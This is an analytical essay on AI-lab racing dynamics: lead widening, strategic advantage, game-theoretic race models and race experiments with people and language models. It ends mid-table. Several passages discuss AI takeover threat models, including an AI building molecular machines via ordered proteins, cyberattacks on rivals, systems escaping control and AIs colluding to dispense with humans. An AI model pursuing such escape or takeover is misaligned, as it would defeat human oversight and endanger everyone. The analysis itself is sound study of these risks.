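A starts at 1.1 and B at 1.0. B reaches 1.1 after 0.091 years, or 33 days, and then repeats A's path, staying 33 days behind for as long as both follow the law. But both progress faster over time, so the same 33 days makes a larger difference. After 0.8 years A is at 9.17 and B at 5.00, and the ratio between them has risen from 1.10 to 1.83.

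The lag stays constant under any law in which a laboratory's growth depends only on its own capability, but the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's depends heavily on the law.

| Growth per year | Lag | A after 0.8 years | B after 0.8 years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 37 days | 1.90 | 1.80 | 1.06 |
| Equal to capability (exponential) | 35 days | 2.45 | 2.23 | 1.10 |
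| Capability squared | 33 days | 9.17 | 5.00 | 1.83 |

If two laboratories' capabilities grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant. The leader pulls away in relative terms only if the growth rate rises with capability, which is what self-amplifying progress means. If returns diminish, the follower catches up in relative terms, even without copying the leader.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, used similar reasoning about evolution. Millions of species are poisonous, but none has far better poison than all the rest, as one would expect if poison gets steadily harder to improve. Humans have no close rivals in intelligence, however, and he took this as evidence against strongly diminishing returns. The comparison with laboratories is imperfect because chimpanzees could not copy the human brain.

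The squared law also exaggerates what could happen in practice, because it makes A's capability infinite after 0.91 years. Yudkowsky doubted that such equations could describe a real self-improving AI, and Hanson complained that anyone can get infinite growth by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out diminishing returns. If each turn of the loop takes some minimum time, as Ord expects, growth would eventually settle at a fast exponential rate. The ratio would then stay at whatever size it had reached.

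At the measured pace of 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a four-month lag is a gap of 5 points. At three times that pace, the same lag is 15 points, nearly the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Under Cunningham and colleagues' conversion between index points and algorithmic efficiency, a laboratory 5 points behind needs about twice as much computing power as the leader to train an equally good model, and one 15 points behind needs about ten times as much.

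The gap can widen even if the follower copies the leader. In the earlier copying example, the follower settled 8 points behind. If automation triples the pace of both laboratories' own research and copying works no faster than before, the gap grows to 24 points. To keep it at 8, the follower would have to copy three times as fast. AI agents that can reproduce a method in days might allow that, but only for methods that somebody publishes or leaks.

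### Seventeen changes of lead

No leader appears to have pulled away recently. Epoch AI counted 17 changes of lead on its index between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader kept first place for about seven weeks. At 15 points a year, seven weeks of progress is only about 2 points.

Release schedules explain part of this. Two laboratories might each release a model every 14 weeks, seven weeks apart, with one always a month ahead in its research. The other would still take first place with each release, because its new model would contain almost three weeks more progress than the leader's last one. The public lead would change every seven weeks even though the same laboratory stayed ahead in research. The count is good evidence that no company had a long lead in released models, but it can't rule out a steady research lead of several weeks.

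It may also be a poor guide to a period when AI does most of the research. For nearly all of those 28 months, having the best model gave a laboratory only a modest advantage in building the next one. Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's research as late as February 2026. If the leader's model comes to do most of its research, a small lead can compound in a way it could not in 2024. Overtaking also gets harder as the pace rises, since a laboratory seven weeks behind at triple speed needs to gain about 6 points to draw level. If the leader keeps its best models for internal use, the top place in the public ranking may keep changing long after one company has pulled away in private.

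### Building on the leader's model

One objection to the idea that self-improvement locks in a lead is that a rival can buy access to the leader's newest model and use it to build the next one, without having paid for the models that came before. On this view, the leader's spending on each round subsidises everyone behind it.

The objection is strongest if the model does most of the research. If a laboratory still depends on its own data, code and records of past experiments, buying a better assistant helps it catch up only partway. The leader could also forbid customers to use the model for competing research. But the Cursor dispute and the long history of distillation suggest that it would have trouble enforcing such a ban and might not want to lose the revenue.

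Withholding the model is a more reliable defence. Access to the leader's model helps the follower only if the delay before release is shorter than the follower's lag. Suppose the leader advances at 45 points a year and the follower's own best model is four months, or 15 points, behind. If the leader sells each model after two months of internal use, the follower can do its research with a model only 7.5 points behind the leader's. If the leader waits six months, the model on sale is 22.5 points behind, which is worse than the one the follower already has.

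However, a leader can't easily make withholding its best model work alone. If a second laboratory is one month behind and sells its model immediately, everyone further back can buy that model, and the leader has given up sales for very little. Withholding works much better for a company that is already well ahead of every other seller. Even then, like UberTool, the company has to pay for its chips without selling its best product.

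A milder defence is to limit each customer's usage. A follower could evade the limit by opening many accounts, but running tens of thousands of research agents would be much easier to spot than collecting answers for distillation.

Computing capacity is probably the strongest reply to the objection, because it applies even when the follower has a perfect copy of the model. Suppose a follower steals the leader's weights but has only a tenth of its chips. If the exponent λ from the production function is about 0.7, a tenth of the research effort gives about a fifth of the pace. The theft closes the gap at once, but if the leader continues to gain 45 points a year and the follower gains 9, the leader is 15 points ahead again after five months.

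A thief with half the leader's chips would keep up for longer, and the same 15 points would take about ten months to return. A thief with more chips than the leader could take the lead and keep it. Stealing methods or buying access to them is therefore the greatest threat to a leader whose rivals have plenty of computing capacity and lack only the methods. It helps a small laboratory much less, unless the laboratory can steal again every few months.

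### From ahead to dominant

A laboratory can be far ahead of its competitors without having power over them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other superiority great enough to achieve complete world domination. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the usual argument for expecting such an advantage. AI that matches the best humans at every mental task could automate most work, and large numbers of these systems would speed up economic growth and technological progress. The resulting economic and technological superiority would become military superiority. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner could dominate everyone else. If it couldn't, the losers could at least resist together, and they might eventually catch up.

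A leader that is four months ahead has four months to turn a new ability into something decisive before the follower has the same ability. If progress becomes three times as fast, those months contain a year's worth of progress at the old rate. But building a new chip factory takes years, so weapons that needed new factories would probably arrive too late. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI avoids this delay by ordering custom proteins over the internet and using them to build molecular machines. A cyberattack on rivals' computers would not need new factories either. The case for dominance after a short lead is much weaker if no such quick route exists and physical production has to come first.

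Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how large an advantage an AI would need to take over the world. Hanson measured capability by something like economic output and reasoned that, since there are nearly ten billion people, the AI would need to be roughly ten billion times as capable as one person. Yudkowsky thought this hugely overestimated the opposition, because few people are scientists, and scientists repeat each other's work and spend only part of their time thinking about the problem in front of them. He suspected that a moderately well-funded project could buy enough computing power to match the thought that humanity actually applies to a given problem.

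Whether the leader pulls away depends largely on whether its rivals' abilities can be combined. Economic output can be, so ten weaker rivals might together outproduce a leader. Scientific insight may not be, and Yudkowsky's example was that four chimpanzees do not equal one human. At the gaps measured so far, more computing power can make up for worse algorithms, which supports Hanson's view. Nobody knows whether it could do so if the gap were many times larger.

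The rest of the world might not wait. Hanson pointed out that if a takeoff lasted two years and became visible after one, other people would have a year in which to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secret for two years is difficult but not unheard of. That was easier to imagine for a small team with ordinary computers than it is for a company with investors, customers and enormous data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a country might start a war to stop a rival from getting such an AI, especially if the rival can't credibly promise not to use it for domination. Believing that the AI would be decisive could be enough to make a country do this, even if the belief was wrong.

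A leader must also keep control of its own systems, or they will hold the advantage instead. Yudkowsky expected leaders to lose control by default. He thought that researchers with a shallow understanding of their AI would set off the jump in capability, and that the AI's aims would drift while it rewrote itself and then become fixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue, against racing, that an AI takeover would harm the winner along with everyone else. They add that controlling the first such system gives no lasting protection, because a later one could still escape control. This concern applies throughout a self-improvement loop, since each system is followed by another.

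A laboratory that is ahead can use its lead to be more cautious, but only until the lead runs out. If it is four months ahead and takes one month longer than its rival to check each new model, its lead is gone after four models. A laboratory that uses none of its lead for extra checking may stay ahead of its competitors and still lose control of its AI.

Close competition would not remove this danger. Yudkowsky told Hanson that it is much easier to argue that AIs will keep pace with each other than that humans will keep pace with AIs. He thought a community of AIs with no built-in concern for people could easily agree to do without them. Hanson expected the AIs to need property rights and courts to keep the peace among themselves, and thought they would leave humans alone because attacking humans would threaten those institutions.

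## How competition changes the speed

A laboratory sets its pace partly in response to its rivals. The earlier comparison of one laboratory with four held total effort fixed, and the comparison of leaders with followers took each one's pace as given. When laboratories choose their own pace, two forces make them go faster than they would if they decided together.

Each laboratory bears only part of the risk its speed adds. Suppose a catastrophe would ruin three equal laboratories, and one of them speeds up in a way that lowers their chance of avoiding it by 1%. Each of the three loses 1% of its expected earnings, but the one that sped up considers only its own loss. Economists call the loss to the other two an externality.

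The other force is the reward for arriving first: the laboratory that does so may win customers and investors who would otherwise have gone to its rivals. If all three speed up equally, none gets ahead, and they have taken on more risk just to reach a powerful new system sooner.

### A model of the takeoff

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) estimates how much each force might matter. In its model, takeoff starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory always devotes 5% of its chips to safety research. It chooses what fraction goes to research that makes models more capable, called the research share, and the rest serve customers.

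Progress speeds up during the takeoff for two reasons. Each laboratory's computing capacity doubles every six months, and better models help with research, which by the end makes progress on the same chips ten times as fast as at the start. Quadrupling computing capacity only doubles the pace. With a research share of 50%, which Gan treats as full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months, and half of the progress happens in the last three. Cutting the share to 25% lengthens the takeoff only to 22.1 months, because a slower laboratory has more chips by the time it reaches each stage.

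Each month that a powerful model is in use adds some danger, and so does training each stronger model, because nobody yet knows the new model's properties. Safety research reduces both kinds of danger. A year of it at the 5% share cuts the danger from every later model to about 36% of what it would have been.

Delay gives safety researchers more time before the most dangerous models arrive, but it also exposes people to the existing models for longer. In Gan's main calculations, the benefit of the extra time outweighs the risk from the longer exposure. If safety researchers learned nothing in that time, slowing down would only add risk.

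Gan measures risk as cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the takeoff. The *value of a month*, V, is how much cumulative hazard falls if every laboratory takes one month longer. At full speed V is 8.3% a month, so one more month would lower cumulative hazard by 0.083 and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

### The racing condition

A laboratory's expected payoff in the model is

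**chance of no catastrophe × discount for waiting × (prize × chance of winning it + basic value)**

The basic value is what every laboratory is worth if no catastrophe happens, whether or not it wins the prize. A catastrophe at any laboratory reduces every laboratory's payoff to zero. Three laboratories that arrive together each have a 33% chance of the prize, while one that arrives a year before the other two has a 55% chance, so a head start helps but is far from guaranteeing the prize.

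Suppose one of the three laboratories considers taking a month longer than its rivals. It loses 0.25% of its expected payoff because the payoff comes a month later, and another 2.5% because it is less likely to win the prize. Only a third of the danger comes from this laboratory's research, so the delay reduces cumulative hazard by only a third of V. The delay is worthwhile for the laboratory if V/3 is at least the combined loss of 2.75%, so V has to be at least 8.25%.

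For any number of equal laboratories, the race settles where

**V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π**

| Symbol | Meaning | Value with three laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| V | Fall in cumulative hazard if every laboratory takes one more month | 8.3% a month at the racing pace |
| N | Number of laboratories | 3 |
| r | Discount rate, the cost of waiting | 0.25% a month |
| κ (kappa) | Contest sensitivity, or how strongly a head start raises the odds of winning | 0.075 per month |
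| π | The prize as a share of the industry's total value if no catastrophe happens | 0.50 |

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle, which is the sum of three parts. The cost of waiting contributes 0.25%. Each laboratory weighs that cost against only a third of the safety benefit. This has the same effect as tripling the cost, so it adds another 0.50%. The contest for the prize adds 0.075 × 2 × 0.50, or 7.5%. The total is 8.25%, which Gan rounds to 8.3%.

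If a common rule slowed all three together, nobody's chance of winning would change, and whoever set the rule would count the whole safety benefit. Another month of delay would then be worthwhile if V was at least 0.25%.

These figures overstate the contest's importance. If each laboratory counted the full hazard from its own research, the contest would add only 2.5% to the hurdle. The other 5% exists because the contest and the laboratories' failure to count all the hazard they cause multiply each other. Removing only the contest cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%. Keeping the contest but making each laboratory count all the hazard it causes cuts it to 33%. Either change achieves more than half the reduction that a common rule would.

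### How long the takeoff lasts

| Arrangement | Research share | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing laboratories | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

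With four laboratories competing, the share of computing spent on capabilities research reaches the model's upper limit of 95%. Safety research takes the other 5%, which leaves none for customers. Raising the capabilities share from 50% to 95% saves only 3.4 months, because extra computing has diminishing returns.

The row for three laboratories is an input to the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and both numbers are judgements. Gan then chose the contest sensitivity that makes three racing laboratories pick a 50% research share. The model is therefore not evidence that a real three-way race would take 18 months. It shows how strong the contest would have to be to produce such a race, and what would happen with a different number of laboratories or under a common rule.

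Those results depend heavily on the contest sensitivity, which nobody has measured. With half the fitted value, three laboratories take 29.4 months and the risk is 49%. With twice the value, they race as fast as four or five laboratories do in the table. The fitted value itself implies only a modest reward for being early. A seven-week lead, the median Epoch AI found among released models, raises a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 13%. If the rest of the model is right, even a reward of that size can produce a hard race.

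The 69 months under a common rule is the least believable figure in the table. At a research share of 0.06%, nearly all the progress depends on computing capacity continuing to double, which would make it almost 3,000 times as large by the end. The rule also maximises the laboratories' joint payoff at the end of the takeoff, so it leaves out what they could earn from customers in the meantime, the benefits of better AI to everyone else, and any harm a catastrophe does outside the industry. The version that adds at most 12 months is a more realistic comparison, and it still lowers the risk from 75% to 47%.

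If the danger is smaller, laboratories would race largely because waiting would bring each of them little extra safety. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the contest explains somewhat less than half of the difference when Gan averages over the order in which the two forces are removed. If the probability at full speed is below about 12%, laboratories would put more than half their computing into research even without a prize for arriving early. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5% to 10%, although those estimates do not assume a takeoff at full speed.

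Competition of this kind may not make progress self-amplifying, because in Burtsev's model a higher research share raises only the pace of progress. But laboratories can also compete by spending less time testing each model before their own researchers use it, which Gan leaves out. That would shorten the cycle time and so raise Burtsev's cap on how fast a small lead can grow.

### Does another laboratory make the race faster?

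In the table, an additional laboratory changes only how the others behave, because Gan keeps the industry's total hazard the same at a given research share, whether there are two laboratories or five. As more laboratories join, each takes into account a smaller fraction of that hazard and has more rivals to take the prize from, so the hurdle keeps rising.

A fourth laboratory is also a fourth place where a catastrophe could start. In a second version of the model, Gan gives each laboratory a fixed amount of hazard of its own, however many others there are. The fraction of the harm that each one counts then stays at a third, and the condition becomes

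**V = 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π**

Each new laboratory adds its own basic value, so the prize becomes a smaller share of the industry's total value. Beyond three laboratories, this outweighs the effect of having more rivals. The table gives the hurdle in both versions. Gan publishes some of the values, and the others follow from the two formulas.

| Number of laboratories | Hurdle if the industry's hazard stays the same | Hurdle if each laboratory adds its own hazard |
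|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 7.5% |

When each laboratory adds its own hazard, five laboratories have no more reason to hurry than two. The total risk still rises with each added laboratory in the cases Gan calculated, from one to five, because there are more sources of danger. If five laboratories raced exactly as fast as three, the probability of catastrophe would be 90%, compared with 75% for three. In the model, five go slightly slower than three, so the probability is a little below 90%.

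The second version is probably more realistic if accidents at different companies are mostly independent. If the main danger is a flaw that every company's models share, a fourth company adds less new risk, and the first version may be more realistic.

In both versions every new laboratory brings its own chips, so neither shows what happens when more companies share the same total resources. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper from May, models that case. In the model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of being the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts some of it from safety to speed, which raises both total speed and the risk of doom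 if somebody reaches AGI.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI only below a critical market size. Above it, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. That can still be rational for each firm if a rival would otherwise get there first and expose everyone to the same danger. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it raises the risk of doom on one side of the critical size and lowers it on the other.

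Competing companies would spend some of the resources they move from safety to speed on duplicating each other's training runs and discoveries. Companies in a divided industry may therefore want to go faster than a single company would, but be less able to. Neither Gan nor Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues settle which effect is larger.

The trade-off between speed and safety goes back to an influential model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe it as a static race, in which developers choose how much safety to sacrifice for speed and never respond to one another's progress. They see Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' paper as adding market structure to the same game. In Gan's model, laboratories race by taking chips from customers without cutting safety research, although a real company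 could also cut safety research.

### Race experiments with people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant ran an imaginary company and competed against one other participant. In every round, each chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round.

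The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. However, a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback depended on how often the player had chosen Unsafe. For a player who had always chosen it, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Under the game's rules, constant racing is far worse for both players than constant safety when the risk is highest. Over nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe reach 68 points each, but a 90% chance of losing them reduces their expected earnings to 6.8.

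People took the risk anyway. Across the three groups they chose Unsafe in 56% of the first five rounds. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in advance that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. Nor did participants' appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task before the race, predict their choices. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the 10% group took more or fewer risks than the others, so that comparison is not much use.)

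The positive findings come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned. A player who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, which fits the idea that one developer's risk-taking pushes others to match it. But in the version of the analysis they had planned, which allows for some pairs being more aggressive than others throughout, the link is less than half as strong and narrowly misses statistical significance.

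The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect is barely significant, and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out players' first moves. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

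The experiment also tests only one of Gan's two forces. Players competed for a prize but faced no shared catastrophe, because a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. The results therefore can't show whether people are more careless with a risk that falls on everyone.

### The same race with language models

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same two-player game to seven language models.

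| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Models with similar averages could behave differently within a race. The best predictor of Claude Sonnet 5's next choice was the opponent's last move, as it was for people. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was whether the model was ahead or behind. People also varied much more from one another than runs of the same model did.

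Instructions describing the company's executive as extremely willing to take risks, rather than extremely cautious, raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models that Pham and colleagues tested for this effect. If companies let AI agents make more of their research decisions, the agents' instructions may matter as much as pressure from rivals.

When three, four or five copies of a model raced each other, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Adding competitors did not steadily increase risk-taking. But the payoffs and prompt length also changed with the number of players, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of competition.

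It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this with a different, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. The seven models in the comparison may have done better or worse.

### When self-interest favours slowing down

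The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes a common argument for racing, that if we don't build it, somebody else will. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would do better by racing, whatever the other side did. Whether an AI race works this way depends on how much the competitors have to lose.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about rival countries, illustrates this with a game in which each country either races towards superintelligence or pauses. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. In a simplified case that follows this approach, two countries are equally capable, a country that races always beats one that pauses, and the loser gets nothing. Winning safely is worth 1 to a country, and a catastrophe is worth −5.

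| | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from pausing | 0.50 | −0.75 |
| Payoff from racing | 0.10 | −0.33 |

If its rival pauses, a country does better to pause too, because racing would risk a catastrophe to improve a chance of winning that is already even. If its rival races, the country does better to race, because pausing would give up the prize without making anyone safer. The two countries therefore need to coordinate, but neither gains by breaking an agreement that the other keeps.

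This result depends on how bad the catastrophe is. If it were less than about 2.3 times as bad as winning is good, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel and colleagues' full model also covers countries with unequal abilities. In some of these cases, the leader prefers to pause, but the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake.

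In *Racing to Ruin*, published in July, Fudenberg and Koh show that a company that cares only about profit may have a reason to stop racing, even though it can't lose more than everything it has. They consider two firms that already earn money from their technology. Each compares the percentage by which further development would raise its profits with the risk of losing all of them.

Suppose another month of research would raise a firm's profits by 3%. If that month carries a 2% risk of disaster, the firm continues whatever its rival does. If the risk is 4%, the firm prefers to stop as long as its rival stops too. When each firm can immediately see what the other does, neither continues past the point where the risk outweighs the gain from moving ahead of a rival that has stopped. Competition still takes them at least as far as a monopolist would go. But if each firm learns too slowly that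 the other has stopped, both may continue until disaster happens.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a later paper that Gan cites, firms can slow down and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that safety knowledge improves at a steady rate and that there is danger only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of it. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is not stable, and they advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. In between, either behaviour can be stable, so two industries with the same technology and profits could behave differently.

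In their model, faster safety progress and greater patience both make restraint easier. To see why faster safety progress helps, suppose that advancing at full speed for a year raises a firm's profits by 10%, while its rival's advance lowers them by 4%. If both race, profits grow by about 6% a year. If safety knowledge improves at half of full speed and both firms advance only that fast, profits grow by about 3%. Racing therefore adds about 3% a year, and is worthwhile only if the risk it brings is equivalent to less than that. If safety knowledge improved at 90% of full speed, racing would add only about 0.6% a year, so a much smaller risk would make both firms prefer restraint.

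Gan's laboratories race despite a 75% risk, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can hold back at high risk without any outside rule. The main reason for the difference is that each of Gan's laboratories chooses one research share for the whole takeoff, so it cannot slow down and wait to see whether the others follow, and speeding up does not provoke a response. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and react, so a firm gains less by racing ahead. Fudenberg and Koh's main results are for two firms, though, and several laboratories that hide their best models from each other would be closer to Gan's case.

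At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Neither of them gave anything up by saying this. But if they meant it, their companies' situation is closer to the game in which each side stops if the other does than to a prisoner's dilemma.

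## How sharing information changes the speed

AI developers could share four kinds of information: methods that make models more capable, methods that make them safer, reports of what has gone wrong, and what each developer is doing. A company that would slow down only if its rivals did needs the last kind. People use "openness" for all four, although their effects differ.

| What developers share | Likely effect on speed | Likely effect on risk |
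|---|---|---|
| Capability methods | Faster if everyone keeps working as hard, slower if sharing removes the reward for being ahead | Mostly follows the speed, though more organisations can then build a dangerous model |
| How far each developer has got | Slower if developers can respond to each other | Usually lower, but higher in a close race where nobody can respond |
| Safety methods | Somewhat faster, because there is less reason to wait | Lower |
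| Incidents | Slower if the reports reveal more danger than people expected, faster if less | Lower if others avoid the same failure |

### Capability methods when effort stays the same

Burtsev simulates three imaginary industries. In the first, closed laboratories share little, and the leader's own reproduction number is exactly 1. In the second, an open ecosystem, every laboratory's own reproduction number is below 1, but each learns a great deal from the others. In the third, rival blocs compete globally, put in more effort, and learn from each other slowly and unequally.

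| | Closed laboratories | Open ecosystem | Global competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort (baseline = 1) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Cycle time | 0.3 years | 0.5 years | 1.0 year |
| Time to the human-level threshold | 10.4 years | 9.8 years | 9.0 years |
| Time from there to the superhuman threshold | 6.1 years | 2.8 years | 4.4 years |
| The same two periods at equal effort | 10.4 and 6.1 years | 7.8 and 2.3 years | 10.8 and 5.3 years |

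The open ecosystem gets from human-level to superhuman AI in less than half the time the closed laboratories take. But the three industries differ in effort and cycle time as well as in openness, so the published figures don't isolate the effect of sharing.

The difference in effort is easy to remove, although Burtsev does not do so. In his equation, a network with an effort of 0.8 and a cycle of 0.5 years follows the same path as one with an effort of 1 and a cycle of 0.4 years, but 1.25 times more slowly. The last row of the table uses this to give all three industries the same effort. Global competition then reaches human-level AI last instead of first, so its early arrival was due to its higher effort.

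The open ecosystem is still the fastest, even though its cycle is longer than that of the closed laboratories. Its advantage over them must come from the strong transfers between its members, since neither effort nor cycle time can explain it. Burtsev chose the strength of those transfers for illustration, and if they were weak enough, the open ecosystem would be slower than the closed laboratories. A cleaner test would vary only how much the laboratories in a single industry learn from each other.

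### Capability methods when laboratories choose their effort

Gan reaches almost the opposite conclusion. He supposes that every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately, so they all work from the same frontier. They then slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly, and the takeoff lasts 69 months instead of 18.

If the three laboratories don't share information, each settles at the racing pace. At that pace, arriving a month before its rivals raises a laboratory's expected payoff by 2.75%, but the extra danger lowers it by about the same amount.

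Now suppose the three laboratories share everything. If one of them does enough extra research to bring the shared frontier forward by a month, all three arrive a month earlier and nobody's odds improve. The laboratory gains only 0.25%, from getting its payoff sooner, while each laboratory loses 8.3% because the whole industry has moved closer to the dangerous models. Each would therefore rather do less research.

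The laboratories keep cutting back on research until it takes up an average of 0.06% of their computing capacity. If the prize no longer depended on speed but each laboratory kept its own frontier, the average would be 0.33% and the takeoff would last 55 months. Gan's condition fixes only the average, so one laboratory could spend 0.18% of its capacity on research while the other two did none.

### Why the two results conflict

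Burtsev holds effort fixed and lets shared discoveries make research more productive. Gan lets laboratories choose their effort but assumes that pooling their findings makes them no more productive, so three laboratories that share everything advance exactly as fast as one laboratory with the same research share.

Gan's formula for the length of the takeoff shows roughly how much this assumption leaves out. Suppose sharing had the same effect as tripling each laboratory's research computing. If the laboratories still spent half their capacity on research, the takeoff would last about 12.5 months instead of 18. To keep it at 18 months, they would have to cut the research share from 50% to about 17%, and sharing would slow the industry only if they cut it further.

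In Gan's model the laboratories would cut it much further, still choosing a takeoff of 69 months but using a third as many chips to get there. This happens because Gan leaves revenue from customers out of the laboratories' payoffs, so they can move chips into or out of research at no cost and use however many their chosen pace requires. A real company has to weigh research against paying customers, and if each chip produced more discoveries, it would have a reason to put more chips into research. The true response probably lies between Burtsev's fixed effort and Gan's complete freedom to adjust.

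Both effects could occur together. In Burtsev's model, stronger transfers raise the network reproduction number, and lower effort doesn't reduce it. An industry that shared everything could therefore pass the threshold for self-amplifying progress and still move slowly because its members were holding back effort. Its slow pace would then depend heavily on them continuing to hold back.

Gan acknowledges that real publication also falls well short of his ideal. Laboratories publish late, keep some research private, and can't stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish. He says that a delay brings back part of the contest for the prize, but it may bring back most of it. If laboratories make the same discoveries in the same order and publish each one after four months, a laboratory that is one month ahead loses nothing by publishing, because its rivals will find the result themselves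 before they can read about it. Publication still limits any lead to four months, but a lead of a few weeks is worth as much as it would be without publication. Late publication does more good if the laboratories are finding different things.

Laboratories might also choose not to publish. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) models a multi-stage race between firms that are unsure how likely they are to succeed. Earlier models concluded that an intermediate success helps the rival as well as the inventor, because the inventor discloses it. In this one, firms can keep quiet, and a success passes to the rival only if one of them solves the first stage soon after the race begins. The paper also lists other researchers' reasons for disclosing, such as signalling strength, deterring cautious competitors and preventing a rival from patenting the same idea,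 but none of these would lead a laboratory to publish everything at once.

A model that combined the two effects would need at least three measurements that nobody has made: how much one laboratory's published discovery raises research productivity elsewhere, apart from helping followers copy it; how much a laboratory changes its research spending when rivals can use its results sooner; and how much of its research it withholds, and for how long. A laboratory that suddenly stopped or resumed publishing would provide a useful test if it and its rivals disclosed their research spending before and after the change.

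### Knowing how far rivals have got

Laboratories can reveal their progress without revealing their methods, for instance by publishing the test scores of an unreleased model. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* concluded that sharing such information could make a race more dangerous, even though it might be expected to calm one by removing the fear of an imaginary lead. In the paper's model, the danger rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own.

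A simple case in the same style shows how this can happen. Two teams each have a capability between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the higher score wins, and it avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. The teams care only about winning without a disaster.

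If neither team knows either team's capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 50%. If they know both capabilities, the weaker team drops its safety level to zero because it has nothing to lose. The stronger team can then win only if its safety level is no larger than its lead. The average lead is one third, so the average probability of disaster rises to 67%.

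When both teams know about the lead, the race is safer if the lead is larger than 0.5 and more dangerous if it is smaller, which happens three times in four. The leading AI companies' released models have mostly been only weeks apart, which looks much more like the dangerous case. In a race experiment with people, Fernández Domingos and Han also found weak evidence that players took more risks when they could see they were behind.

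But each team in this example chooses only once and can't respond to its rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms can respond, so knowing a rival's progress helps them hold back.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm sees its rival's models only when they are released, some time after the rival has built them. A firm can use this delay to race ahead unseen. By the time its rival responds, the firm has a lead that the rival cannot close, because both are now going at full speed. A longer delay makes this lead bigger and racing more tempting.

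The longest delay that restraint can survive depends on how dangerous it is to race. In the earlier example of two firms, a year at full speed raises a firm's profits by 10%, its rival's progress lowers them by 4%, and safety knowledge advances at half of full speed. The figures below come from solving Fudenberg and Koh's equation for this case, with a discount rate of 10% a year and a constant risk whenever capability is ahead of safety.

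| Yearly risk while capability is ahead of safety | Longest delay at which restraint can hold |
|---|---|
| Below 3% | Restraint never holds |
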